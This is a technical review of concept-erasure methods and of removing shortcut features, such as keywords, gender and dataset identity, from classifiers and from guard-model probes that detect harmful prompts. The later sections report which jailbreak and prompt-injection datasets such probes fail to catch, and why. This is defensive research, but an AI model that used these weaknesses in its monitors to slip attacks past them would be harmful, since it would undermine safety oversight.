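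In one of their tests, the shortcut was the background colour of handwritten digits, which correlated with the digit in the training data (0.8) but not in the test data. Erasing colour raised digit-recognition accuracy from 79.9% to 87.1%. This is encouraging, but background colour has no bearing on which digit someone wrote. In that respect it is more like the question mark in a harmful prompt than the word "kill", which can be evidence of harm.

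Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, compare the two distributions directly. Their method, LEOPARD, minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which for a keyword is:

MMD² = average similarity of two texts with the keyword + average similarity of two texts without it − 2 × average similarity of one text of each kind

The kernel measures how similar two texts are. If the two groups occupy different regions, texts are more similar within a group than across groups, and the MMD is large. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

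LEOPARD's eraser is an orthogonal projection, so it can only keep or delete directions. It can hide a concept from nonlinear probes by deleting every direction in which the classes' distributions differ, but this may take hundreds of directions. Saillenfest and Lemberger got better results when they applied LEACE first, because matching distributions alone struggled to remove strong linear signals. On GloVe, they kept 125 of 300 directions and cut a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 51.8%. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human similarity ratings fell only from 0.70 to 0.64.

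### Obliviator's independence criterion

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) replace the projection with a series of neural networks. Their method, Obliviator, measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).

Ordinary covariance can miss a nonlinear relationship, as it does between x and the keyword in the example above. HSIC can detect such relationships because it adds up the squared covariances over all pairs of functions, one of the representation and one of the concept. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent. The functions have to be smooth, because in a finite dataset some irregular function will always seem to predict the concept.

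For n texts, the estimate is:

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / n²

K is a table of how similar each pair of representations is, L is the same table for the concept labels, and H subtracts averages. HSIC is large if texts with the same label tend to have similar representations. For a concept with two values, HSIC equals MMD² times a constant, so Obliviator and LEOPARD measure dependence in essentially the same way. They differ in how they transform the representations and preserve other information.

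Obliviator works in rounds, and each round has an encoder step and a realignment step. In the encoder step, a small network turns the current vector x′ into a new vector z. For a keyword k and harm label y, training would minimise:

HSIC(z, k) − a × HSIC(z, x) − b × HSIC(z, x′) − c × HSIC(z, y)

The first term removes the keyword. The others favor keeping z related to the original vector x, the current vector x′ and the harm label y. Without task labels, Obliviator drops the y term. Akbari and colleagues keep the x and x′ terms even when they have labels, because HSIC combines many relationships into one number. Training can raise that number while discarding a weak but useful relationship with y, which may be easier to detect through x or x′.

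In the realignment step, Obliviator searches for functions of z that vary as strongly as possible with x, x′ and y but have zero covariance with the keyword. The values of these functions become the input to the next round, which makes useful information easier for the next encoder to find and preserve. When Akbari and colleagues used a single encoder without rounds or realignment, the accuracy of gender probes on the biographies stopped falling before it reached chance.

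Obliviator is evaluated after each round by training new classifiers for the concept and the task and plotting the two accuracies against each other. The curve shows how much task accuracy is lost with each further reduction in leakage, which a single final score would not show. On fine-tuned BERT, the best earlier method left probe accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance on three datasets, while Obliviator brought it close to chance.

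### An autoencoder that receives the concept separately

Simai and colleagues object to the way Obliviator preserves information. If an encoder multiplies all its outputs by a tiny number, HSIC(z, x) falls almost to zero, though z contains as much information as before. Obliviator normalises its vectors, which prevents this problem, but a high HSIC still doesn't guarantee that z contains as much information as possible.

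They use reconstruction instead. An encoder turns x into a code z of 512 numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z and the concept label. Applied to a keyword, training would minimise:

average squared reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(z, k)

The decoder receives k separately, so the code only needs to contain everything else that helps to rebuild x. A guard model would read only the code, so it wouldn't need k for a new prompt.

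Theorem 1 in the paper describes the ideal result. It uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A label that is harmful half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information, written I, is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the code is independent of the keyword, then:

I(z; x) = H(x | k) − H(x | z, k)

The last term is the uncertainty about x that remains given both the code and the keyword. If reconstruction is perfect, this term is zero, so the code contains as much information about x as any code independent of the keyword can.

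The theorem doesn't show that training will reach this ideal. Perfect reconstruction and exact independence are conditions on the whole population of texts, while training uses a finite sample and can stop at an imperfect solution. The theorem also assumes that x is a combination of k and other content u that is independent of k. This assumption fails here because harm is not independent of the keyword.

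### Accuracy after erasure

The table compares the methods on BERT representations of the biographies. Always guessing "male" is right about 54% of the time. Saillenfest and Lemberger produced the first five rows with a standard small neural network as the probe, and Simai and colleagues produced the last three with a stronger five-layer network.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
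|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 of 768 directions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 directions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The autoencoder loses about six points of profession accuracy, far less than the others, although it uses no profession labels. Simai and colleagues reported the best of five training runs for each setting, so the figures in their rows may be slightly optimistic.

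How much profession accuracy is lost also depends on the language model. With representations from DeepSeek 7B, the autoencoder kept profession accuracy at 76.3% with gender accuracy at about 57%. Akbari and colleagues report only mild losses for Obliviator on this model when it uses profession labels, and suggest that more capable models separate gender from profession better. But when Simai and colleagues ran Obliviator on the same model, profession accuracy fell from about 85% to between 50% and 70%, depending on the version.

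The ranking changes on tweets, where the concept to erase is the author's race, inferred from dialect. Saillenfest and Lemberger used a dataset with equal numbers of each race and sentiment. FaRM and KRaM both cut race accuracy from 88.0% to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. LEOPARD left race accuracy higher, at 57.2%, and sentiment accuracy lower, at 70.2%, even though it kept only 15 directions. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of a linear projection.

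The autoencoder erased race less completely on a related task, detecting whether a tweet mentions another user. A four-layer neural network still predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, a support vector machine with 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a text by the most similar training examples, with 57.3%. Chance was 50.1%. Accuracy at detecting mentions was about 70%.

### What a failed probe proves

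The results from those three probes differ enough to show that relying on just one can be misleading. Judged by the neural network alone, the autoencoder would have seemed to remove almost all information about race, but the simple nearest-neighbour method recovered more.

Akbari and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy. After they erased gender with a single four-layer encoder, neural network probes did no better than chance, but a support vector machine reached about 80% accuracy. Once the realignment step had reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The erasure had not removed the information, but the networks had not learned to extract it. Akbari and colleagues now train three neural networks and seven support vector machines for each test and report the highest accuracy.

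An edit can also hide information without removing any. Simai and colleagues tested MiMiC, an invertible method that matches the averages and covariances of two groups, on a model's representations of toxic and non-toxic prompts. New probes detected toxicity 71.3% of the time after the edit, but 84.9% of the time after they reversed it. Reversing an edit can't create information, so the lower figure understated how much information about toxicity the edited vectors still contained.

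Akbari and colleagues also check a probe's accuracy on its own training data. If even a large network can't memorise which texts have the concept, the representations of texts with and without it probably overlap closely. Their five-layer probe's training accuracy fell almost to chance, which is better evidence that the concept was removed than poor accuracy on new texts alone.

Simai and colleagues tested independence without a probe. They calculated HSIC between the autoencoder's codes and race on new tweets, then shuffled the race labels 500 times to see what values would arise by chance. They repeated the test on 20 separate samples of each size. If the codes were independent of race, about one sample in 20 should fail by chance.

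| Task the tweets come from | Failures with 1,000 tweets | With 2,000 tweets | With 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting mentions | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Detecting sentiment | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The codes therefore still depended on race, but samples of 1,000 tweets were too small to show it. The dependence was weak, with HSIC at least 67 times lower than for the original BERT vectors, which failed every test at every sample size. A dependence this weak might have little effect on a guard model's verdicts, but Theorem 1 assumes exact independence.

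### Keywords are not independent of harm

Theorem 1 assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping. A keyword like "kill" violates this assumption because it appears more often in harmful prompts than in safe ones. An engineer could correct that by choosing a balanced set of prompts, but some dependence would remain because the keyword is also part of what makes some requests harmful.

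Few concepts in text are separate from the rest of the content. In the toxicity experiment, Simai and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics and found that topic alone predicted toxicity 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An eraser that pushed toxicity detection below 71.4% would have to remove some information about the topic.

Akbari and colleagues measured how erasing one attribute does more damage to another when the two are correlated. They erased race from representations of tweets without using sentiment labels, and varied how closely race and sentiment matched. At the 80% setting, 80% of the happy tweets came from one racial group and 80% of the sad tweets came from the other.

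| Sentiment accuracy | 50% match | 60% match | 70% match | 80% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| When race accuracy has fallen to 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| When race accuracy has fallen to 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Erasure lowers performance by less than one point when race and sentiment are unrelated, and by more than 14 points when they match 80% of the time. Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of the true dependence. That may explain part of the loss, but some would be unavoidable even with a perfect estimate.

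### How much harm information has to go

Suppose half of all texts are harmful, half contain the keyword, and the two labels agree in 80% of texts, as in the earlier two-feature example. If r(x) is independent of k, its information about harm has an upper limit:

I(r(x); y) ≤ I(r(x); y, k) = I(r(x); k) + I(r(x); y | k) ≤ H(y | k)

The first step holds because r(x) can't tell us more about y alone than about y and k together. The equals sign splits that joint information into what r(x) reveals about the keyword and what it adds about harm once the keyword is known. Independence makes the first part zero. The second part can't exceed the uncertainty about harm that remains once the keyword is known:

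H(y | k) = −0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits

The harm label contains 1 bit of information. The keyword provides 0.28 bits of that, so erasing it must remove at least 0.28 bits of information about harm.

The actual loss is larger. The table shows how the best possible eraser, given both labels, would assign one of three codes to each of 100 texts.

| Group | Texts | Code "harmful" | Code "safe" | Code "undecided" |
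|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, keyword | 40 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Harmful, no keyword | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, keyword | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Safe, no keyword | 40 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Each code covers equal numbers of texts with and without the keyword, so it carries no information about the keyword. The code "harmful" can cover only 20 texts, because only ten harmful texts lack the keyword and each must be paired with one that has it. The same limit applies to "safe". The other 60 texts are half harmful and half safe, so their code carries no information about harm. Overall, the codes keep only 0.4 bits of information about harm and lose 0.6 bits.

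A guard model that reads this code gets the 40 decided texts right and half of the others, for an accuracy of 70%. No guard whose verdicts are independent of the keyword could do better. Such a guard must flag the same share of texts with and without the keyword, although 80% of the first group are harmful and only 20% of the second. Whatever that share is, the guard's error rates in the two groups add up to at least 60%, so it is wrong on at least 30% of all texts. A guard that flagged every text with the keyword and no others would be right 80% of the time.

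The table also shows why reconstruction may fail to preserve harm information in the code. All the undecided texts with the keyword are harmful, and all those without it are safe, so a decoder that receives both the code and the keyword can recover every harm label. The autoencoder could reconstruct its input perfectly from a code independent of the keyword, together with the keyword itself, while the code alone gives the guard model only 0.4 bits of information about harm. Giving the guard the keyword as well would restore the missing information, but it would also bring back the shortcut.

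### The general limit on perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves a similar limit for all the information in a representation. If r(x) is independent of k, then:

I(r(x); x) ≤ H(x | k)

The proof assumes finitely many possible representations, each belonging to a single concept value. In this setting, an eraser can sometimes reach the limit. Suppose two representations occur only with the keyword and two only without it, all equally often. The eraser can pair each representation from the first group with one from the second and give both the same code. The code hides the keyword and preserves every other distinction. If the probabilities in the two groups don't match, the paper's method also has to blur some distinctions within a group.

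When the limit is reachable, erasing whether a keyword is present removes at most 1 bit of information. This is very little for a representation of thousands of numbers, but the harm label also contains only 1 bit, so the loss can still be large for a guard model. Even then, a measure of general quality, such as the reconstruction error, might barely change.

An engineer could also accept some leakage, but the paper shows that each bit of information kept beyond the limit reveals at least one bit about the concept.

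### Why conditional erasure escapes the bound

The bound on harm information applies only to marginal erasure, because it depends on r(x) containing no information about the keyword over all texts taken together. Conditional erasure allows a representation that contains only the correct verdict, which keeps the full 1 bit of harm information.

That representation still contains 0.28 bits of information about the keyword, because the keyword is more common in harmful texts. These are the same 0.28 bits as in the bound. Marginal erasure has to remove this information from the harm information, while conditional erasure leaves it in place.

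As published, neither Obliviator nor the autoencoder erases conditionally. Obliviator can use task labels to preserve information, but its objective is still independence over all texts, so the bound applies to it. An engineer could adapt either method by penalising the HSIC between the code and the keyword, computed separately for harmful and safe texts. This would require harm labels during training, but the finished encoder would take only x as input.

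An alternative is to balance the training data so that the keyword is equally common in harmful and safe texts. H(y | k) is then 1 bit and the bound no longer implies any loss, which fits the small loss in the 50% column for tweets. But balanced data doesn't make marginal erasure equivalent to conditional erasure. A code that records only whether the keyword and harm labels agree is independent of the keyword in balanced data, yet among harmful texts it reveals which ones contain the keyword. A separate penalty for each harm label would rule out such a code.

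## Ablating gender features compared with deleting gendered words

The erasers described so far need labels for the concept and work best when those labels differ from the task labels on some texts. Suppose "kill" appears in every harmful training prompt and in no safe one. The keyword label is then identical to the harm label, so LEACE would remove the direction that separates harmful prompts from safe ones. Conditional erasure would have nothing to compare, because prompts with the same harm label would all have the same keyword label.

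Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, proposed a method for this situation, called SHIFT. Instead of labelled counterexamples, it uses a person's judgement about what individual sparse autoencoder features represent. A sparse autoencoder approximates a representation as a sum of feature directions:

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is for the text, which is usually zero. The constant b is the same for every text, and ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. SHIFT then has four steps:

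1. Train a classifier on the biased data and estimate how much its loss would change if each feature were zero.
2. Inspect the most influential features and decide which are irrelevant to the task. The inspector looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and the words it makes the language model more likely to predict.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features, which means setting them to zero. This subtracts fᵢ(x)vᵢ from the representation and leaves the rest in place, including the error ε(x).
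4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

Testing every feature separately in step 1 would take thousands of runs. Marks and colleagues instead estimate the effect of removing each feature from how steeply the loss changes with its activation, measured at ten points between zero and the actual value.

SHIFT doesn't guarantee erasure. The autoencoders in this experiment left 1% to 15% of the variance in the representations unexplained, and any gender information in that unexplained part remains after the ablation.

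### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on the biographies, using Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 influential features irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.

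In the table, gender accuracy is how often the profession classifier's prediction matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender would score 50%.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, not retrained | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
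| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT matched the average accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. Features chosen by human judgement worked at least as well as those chosen by an automatic method with access to the balanced data. Ablating individual neurons worked much worse, probably because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the neurons that respond to gender also help to identify the profession.

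Retraining didn't bring the shortcut back, as it partly had after LEACE, even though gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training data. With the main gender features gone, profession was apparently easier to learn than gender. But these figures only measure how much the profession classifier uses gender, and a new probe trained to predict gender might still have found it.

On Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, ablation alone raised profession accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%, and worst-group accuracy was 50.0%. Retraining raised these figures to 95.0% and 92.9%, so the ablation had disrupted the classifier without destroying the profession information.

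### The same result without an autoencoder

Deleting gendered words from the training data is much simpler than SHIFT with retraining and works about as well on this task. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (2025) describes deleting pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biased training biographies, then training an ordinary linear probe on Pythia-70M's layer 1. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy on balanced data and 89.2% in the worst group.

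Word deletion gave only 86.5% at layer 4, where Marks and colleagues had placed their classifier. If someone chose layer 1 because it did best on the balanced data, the comparison slightly favors word deletion, since SHIFT is meant for cases where no such data exist. Still, 86.5% is far above the original classifier's 61.9%.

The task hardly needs a language model. A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the token appears. The average embedding of a biography therefore depends on which words it contains but not on their order or context. With averaged embeddings from another model, a probe trained on the biased biographies with their gendered words deleted reached 92.7%, and one trained on balanced data with the words left in reached 89%.

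De-Arteaga and colleagues found that classifiers could still identify gender about two thirds of the time after a similar deletion. The remaining clues evidently did little harm here. Nurses and professors have very different biographies, so once the obvious gender words were gone, a probe could tell the two professions apart without relying much on the weaker clues.

SHIFT also seems to have worked largely by removing words. Of its 55 ablated features, ten belonged to the autoencoder for the embeddings. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% from ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave a similar average accuracy, 84%, but a worst-group accuracy of 58.5%.

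Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, had already found much the same pattern. They varied where in Pythia-70M they ablated gender features:

| Location of the ablated features | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 59% |
| Embeddings and layers 0–4 | 88% |
| Embeddings only | 86% |
| Layers 0–4 only | 84% |
| Layers 3–4 only | 81% |
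| Layer 4 only, with a newer type of autoencoder | 90% |

The last row is the best evidence for SHIFT. The newer type of autoencoder, TopK, keeps only a fixed number of the most active features for each token. A single TopK autoencoder at layer 4 outperformed the 16 older ones used in the original experiment, without touching the embeddings. However, a feature at layer 4 can still do little more than record that "she" appeared earlier in the network, so this result doesn't show that SHIFT can handle a shortcut that depends on context.

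### Marks's reply

Samuel Marks, who led the original work, accepted the criticism in a comment on the reanalysis. Marks wrote that SHIFT had worked as intended, since the classifier did not simply relearn gender from what the ablation left behind, but that the word-deletion result meant it had not beaten simpler methods.

Marks also thought it "a bit shaky" to defend SHIFT on the natural grounds that word deletion will fail on harder tasks while there is no reason to expect SHIFT to. If SHIFT succeeded only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, it could fail in the same cases. He regarded the results without embedding features as very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally, and said only further experiments could settle the matter.

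He did see one advantage in inspecting influential features, which is that it could reveal a correlation nobody had noticed, whereas an engineer must already know about a shortcut to delete the right words. This could help with a guard model, because few people would have guessed that "of" and "the" were associated with harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data. But counting words in the training data also reveals that kind of shortcut, with less work.

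In a separate comment, Marks was less sure that interpretability is useful for discovering spurious correlations, and noted that ordinary linear probes can also identify them. He placed more weight on SHIFT's ability to remove a known correlation without labelled data that isolates the unwanted concept. Deleting words can also do this when the shortcut consists of a few known words. SHIFT would be distinctly useful for shortcuts that no word list captures, but the biographies don't test that.

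### Harder tasks and lower scores

Karvonen and colleagues automated SHIFT to try it on more tasks. They ranked features by multiplying each feature's effect on the classifier's score by the difference in its average activation between the two classes. A feature that is equally active on average in both classes gets a ranking value of zero, however strongly it affects the classifier.

A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, replaced the human inspector. Its agreement with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 for features related to gender and 0.58 for those related to profession. This agreement is only moderate, even though the question is fairly easy. Deciding whether a weapons feature is relevant to harm would be much harder.

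The larger Gemma model was also less prone to the shortcut. When its classifier was trained with a large batch size, a common setting, its verdicts matched gender less than 55% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues had to use smaller batches to get a classifier that relied on both gender and profession. Even then, it relied mostly on profession, so they reversed the task and ablated profession features to improve the prediction of gender. The best autoencoder raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83% for professors and nurses, and from 69% to 94% for architects and journalists. These are the best results from many autoencoders, so the first one an engineer tries will probably do worse.

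Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned the procedure into a standard test called spurious correlation removal. It uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the shortcut, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with sentiment as the shortcut. In the biased training data for books and CDs, for instance, the sentiment of a review perfectly predicts which product it is about. The score is:

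score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained for the intended task − accuracy before)

A score of 0 means ablation didn't help, and 1 means it fully closed the gap. On this scale, the original SHIFT experiment without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

Typical scores on the harder test are much lower. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it on a widely used autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 features. Ablating ten features scored 0.174, and ablating 500 scored 0.351. For a classifier that starts at 65% accuracy and could reach 95%, these scores would mean about 70% and 76%, so almost two thirds of the gap would remain even after ablating 500 features. The comparison with 0.86 isn't exact, since the original experiment used a different model, ablated features in many layers and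 relied on human inspection.

One reason may be that autoencoders spread a concept across several features. In the *SAEBench* experiments, most designs did worse on this test as the number of features grew, possibly because a larger autoencoder splits a broad concept into many narrow ones. A broad feature can also have arbitrary gaps. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to 95% of words starting with S, while other features cover the remaining 5%. If a feature for weapons didn't respond to "grenade", ablating it would leave the shortcut intact for that word. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, did best on the test and generally improved with size.

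Chanin recommends against using this test to compare autoencoders, so these rankings deserve some caution. On artificial data whose true features were known, Chanin built a perfect autoencoder from those features. It scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders when ten features were ablated. With 500 ablated features, autoencoders that matched the true features more closely tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.64). On Gemma, scores with 500 ablated features fell as the autoencoders trained for longer. A score still measures how much accuracy one ablation recovered, but an engineer can't assume that a more faithful autoencoder would remove a shortcut better.

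The score also doesn't show whether deleting words would have worked equally well. Marks suggested making that comparison on the Amazon reviews. Sentiment would be harder to delete than gender, because it is spread over many words and depends on context, as in "not good".

### When the word is part of the request

Word deletion is the baseline that any method that edits a guardrail's internals has to beat. It needs no autoencoder, and an engineer can see exactly what it removes. It may be enough for a shortcut with no bearing on harm, such as a question mark.

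Deleting a word fails when the word carries part of the meaning. Deleting "bomb" from "How do I build a car bomb?" leaves "How do I build a car?", which is safe. Deletion also can't remove shortcuts that aren't words, such as the sentence structure that led probes to flag requests for bread.

Ablating a feature of the embeddings has the same weakness as deleting the word. The embedding of "bomb" is the same in a request for a car bomb and in a question about how not to bomb a test, so ablation removes the same information from both. To do better than deletion, an internal method has to act at a later layer, where the network has combined the word with its context. There, one feature might respond to attacks and another to failing a test, and an engineer could ablate features that respond to the bare word while keeping the one for attacks. But the evidence for SHIFT is weakest here, since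 ablating only the features beyond the embeddings helped the worst group much less.

Step 2 of SHIFT also becomes harder, because a feature for explosives is relevant to harm but not enough to establish it. Keeping the feature preserves the shortcut, but ablating it may make the classifier miss harmful requests.

Shan and Mueller (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They ablated selected features in Gemma 2 9B, which reduced its race and gender stereotypes about professions without making it worse at recognising demographic groups from names. A guard model similarly needs to recognise the word "bomb" without treating it as proof of harm, but the word must still have some influence on its verdict, unlike a stereotype, which can be removed completely.

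## Removing dataset identity from malicious-prompt probes

A shortcut can be much broader than a word. The probes Wang and colleagues tested learned from one harmful and one harmless dataset, so any difference between the two predicted the label. Training on many datasets should make shortcuts harder to learn, because a shortcut would have to work on all of them. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this helps, then tried to erase the information about which dataset a prompt came from.

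The benchmark pools 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious samples are harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless samples include company emails from Enron and ordinary instructions for chatbots. For most tests Fomin merged a small dataset into a similar one, leaving 17 datasets, of which six are entirely malicious, five entirely harmless and six mixed. The main probe is a logistic regression on Llama 3.1 8B's last-layer activations at the end of the user's message. Fomin repeated the comparison on three other language models.

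### Holding out one dataset at a time

Ordinary five-fold cross-validation splits the pooled samples into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. For almost every test prompt, the training data then includes other prompts from the same dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation instead trains on 16 datasets and tests on the remaining one, repeating this until each of the 17 has been held out once.

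Fomin compares the two by AUC (area under the curve), the measure that He and colleagues used for keyword detection. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
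| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the share of pairs in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. Results also vary widely between datasets, which the average does not show. At the default threshold, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both contain direct harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, where the attack is in the output of a software tool, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of it. The Llama probe also wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. *Looking Inside*, a post about the research published by Fomin's employer, Zenity Labs, recommends using the probe only as part of a larger detection system.

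Not all of this loss comes from shortcuts. For example, the probe classified 99.5% of Mosscap's test prompts correctly when its training data included other Mosscap prompts, and 79.4% when it didn't. Every Mosscap sample contains the same instruction to protect the password "LIGHTHOUSE", which makes the dataset easy to recognise. But Mosscap is also the benchmark's only collection of password-extraction attacks, so a probe trained without it has never seen this kind of attack and might miss some of them even if it used no shortcuts. The gap also averaged 12.5 points on five of the datasets that contain both labels, so single-label datasets don't fully explain it.

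The accuracy figures from Wang and colleagues don't show whether probes rank new prompts badly or only have a misplaced threshold. Fomin found both problems. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so no single threshold suited them all. On BIPIA, which hides malicious instructions in emails, code and tables, AUC was only 0.655, which reflects poor ranking that changing the threshold can't fix.

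### Features that depend on one dataset

To look for shortcuts, Fomin trained a second classifier on sparse autoencoder features and checked how its weights changed when each dataset was absent from training. A feature's coefficient retention is its lowest weight across these runs, divided by its weight when all the datasets are present. Suppose there are three datasets and two features:

| Training data | Weight of feature A | Weight of feature B |
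|---|---|---|
| All three datasets | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Without Enron | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Without Mosscap | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Without AdvBench | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Retention | 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9 | 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15 |

Feature A predicts malice about equally well whichever dataset is missing. Feature B owes most of its weight to Mosscap.

Fomin counts a feature as a dataset shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, this cutoff flagged 14 on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). On Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 would flag 14% of the features and a cutoff of 0.7 would flag 56%. Six of the 14 Llama features flagged at 0.5 were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so a simple comparison of the two classes would have made them look useful. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when a single mixed dataset was left out.

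However, a feature with low retention may still be relevant to harm. A feature that detects attempts to extract a password would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, even though it detects a real attack. The 28% and 44% are therefore shares of features that depend on particular datasets, and some of those features may be worth keeping.

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a sample came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the sparse autoencoder features and 89.1% using the raw activations, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. The representation clearly encodes dataset identity, though this alone doesn't show that the harm probe uses it.

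### Projecting out the dataset directions

The most direct attempt at erasure took three steps:

1. Train a logistic regression on the raw activations to tell the 17 datasets apart. It learns one vector of 4,096 weights per dataset.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to these weight vectors, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation among them, and keep the top 16.
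3. Remove every activation's components along those 16 directions, then repeat the leave-one-dataset-out evaluation.

Sixteen directions can capture everything such a classifier uses, because only the differences between its 17 scores affect which dataset it names.

Average accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, from 81.8% to about 80%. When Fomin removed 16 random directions instead, it changed by a mean of only 0.02 points over ten trials. Accuracy on some datasets changed much more, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

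The projection even had an advantage that a deployed system would lack, because the dataset classifier was trained on all 17 datasets, including the one held out from the harm probe's training in each test. But the projection was applied only once. Experience with iterative nullspace projection suggests that a new classifier could still have identified many datasets from the remaining directions, so the result doesn't show what complete linear erasure would do.

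Fomin attributes the fall in accuracy to a partial overlap between the directions that identify datasets and those that indicate harm. About 9.2% of the original harm probe's weight lay within the 16 removed directions, compared with 0.4% for random directions, so the removal took away some of what the probe had been using. That weight could reflect a dataset shortcut, real harm information or both, but the fall in accuracy suggests that at least some of it was useful on new datasets.

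### Why dataset identity carries harm information

Some overlap between dataset identity and harm is hard to avoid in this benchmark, because every AdvBench prompt is malicious and every prompt in Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, is harmless. A classifier can tell AdvBench from Dolly by recognising harm, and the projection then removes the directions it used. Marginal erasure of a keyword has the same problem.

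Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019), in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, prove that if the text determines the label and the label is statistically dependent on the dataset, no representation can be independent of the dataset and still allow perfect classification. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a related lower bound on the combined error over two datasets whose label proportions differ.

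The bound on nonlinear erasure from earlier shows how severe the conflict would be here. With d for the dataset, a representation r(x) that is independent of d satisfies:

I(r(x); y) ≤ H(y | d)

If every dataset had only one label, the dataset would determine the label, and H(y | d) would be zero. Perfect erasure of dataset identity would then remove all the information about harm. With Fomin's mixed datasets, some of that information could remain. The dataset sizes and label proportions give an H(y | d) of about 0.26 bits, so perfect erasure could preserve at most that much of the almost 1 bit in the harm label. The projection removed far less than perfect erasure would, which is probably why accuracy fell so little on average.

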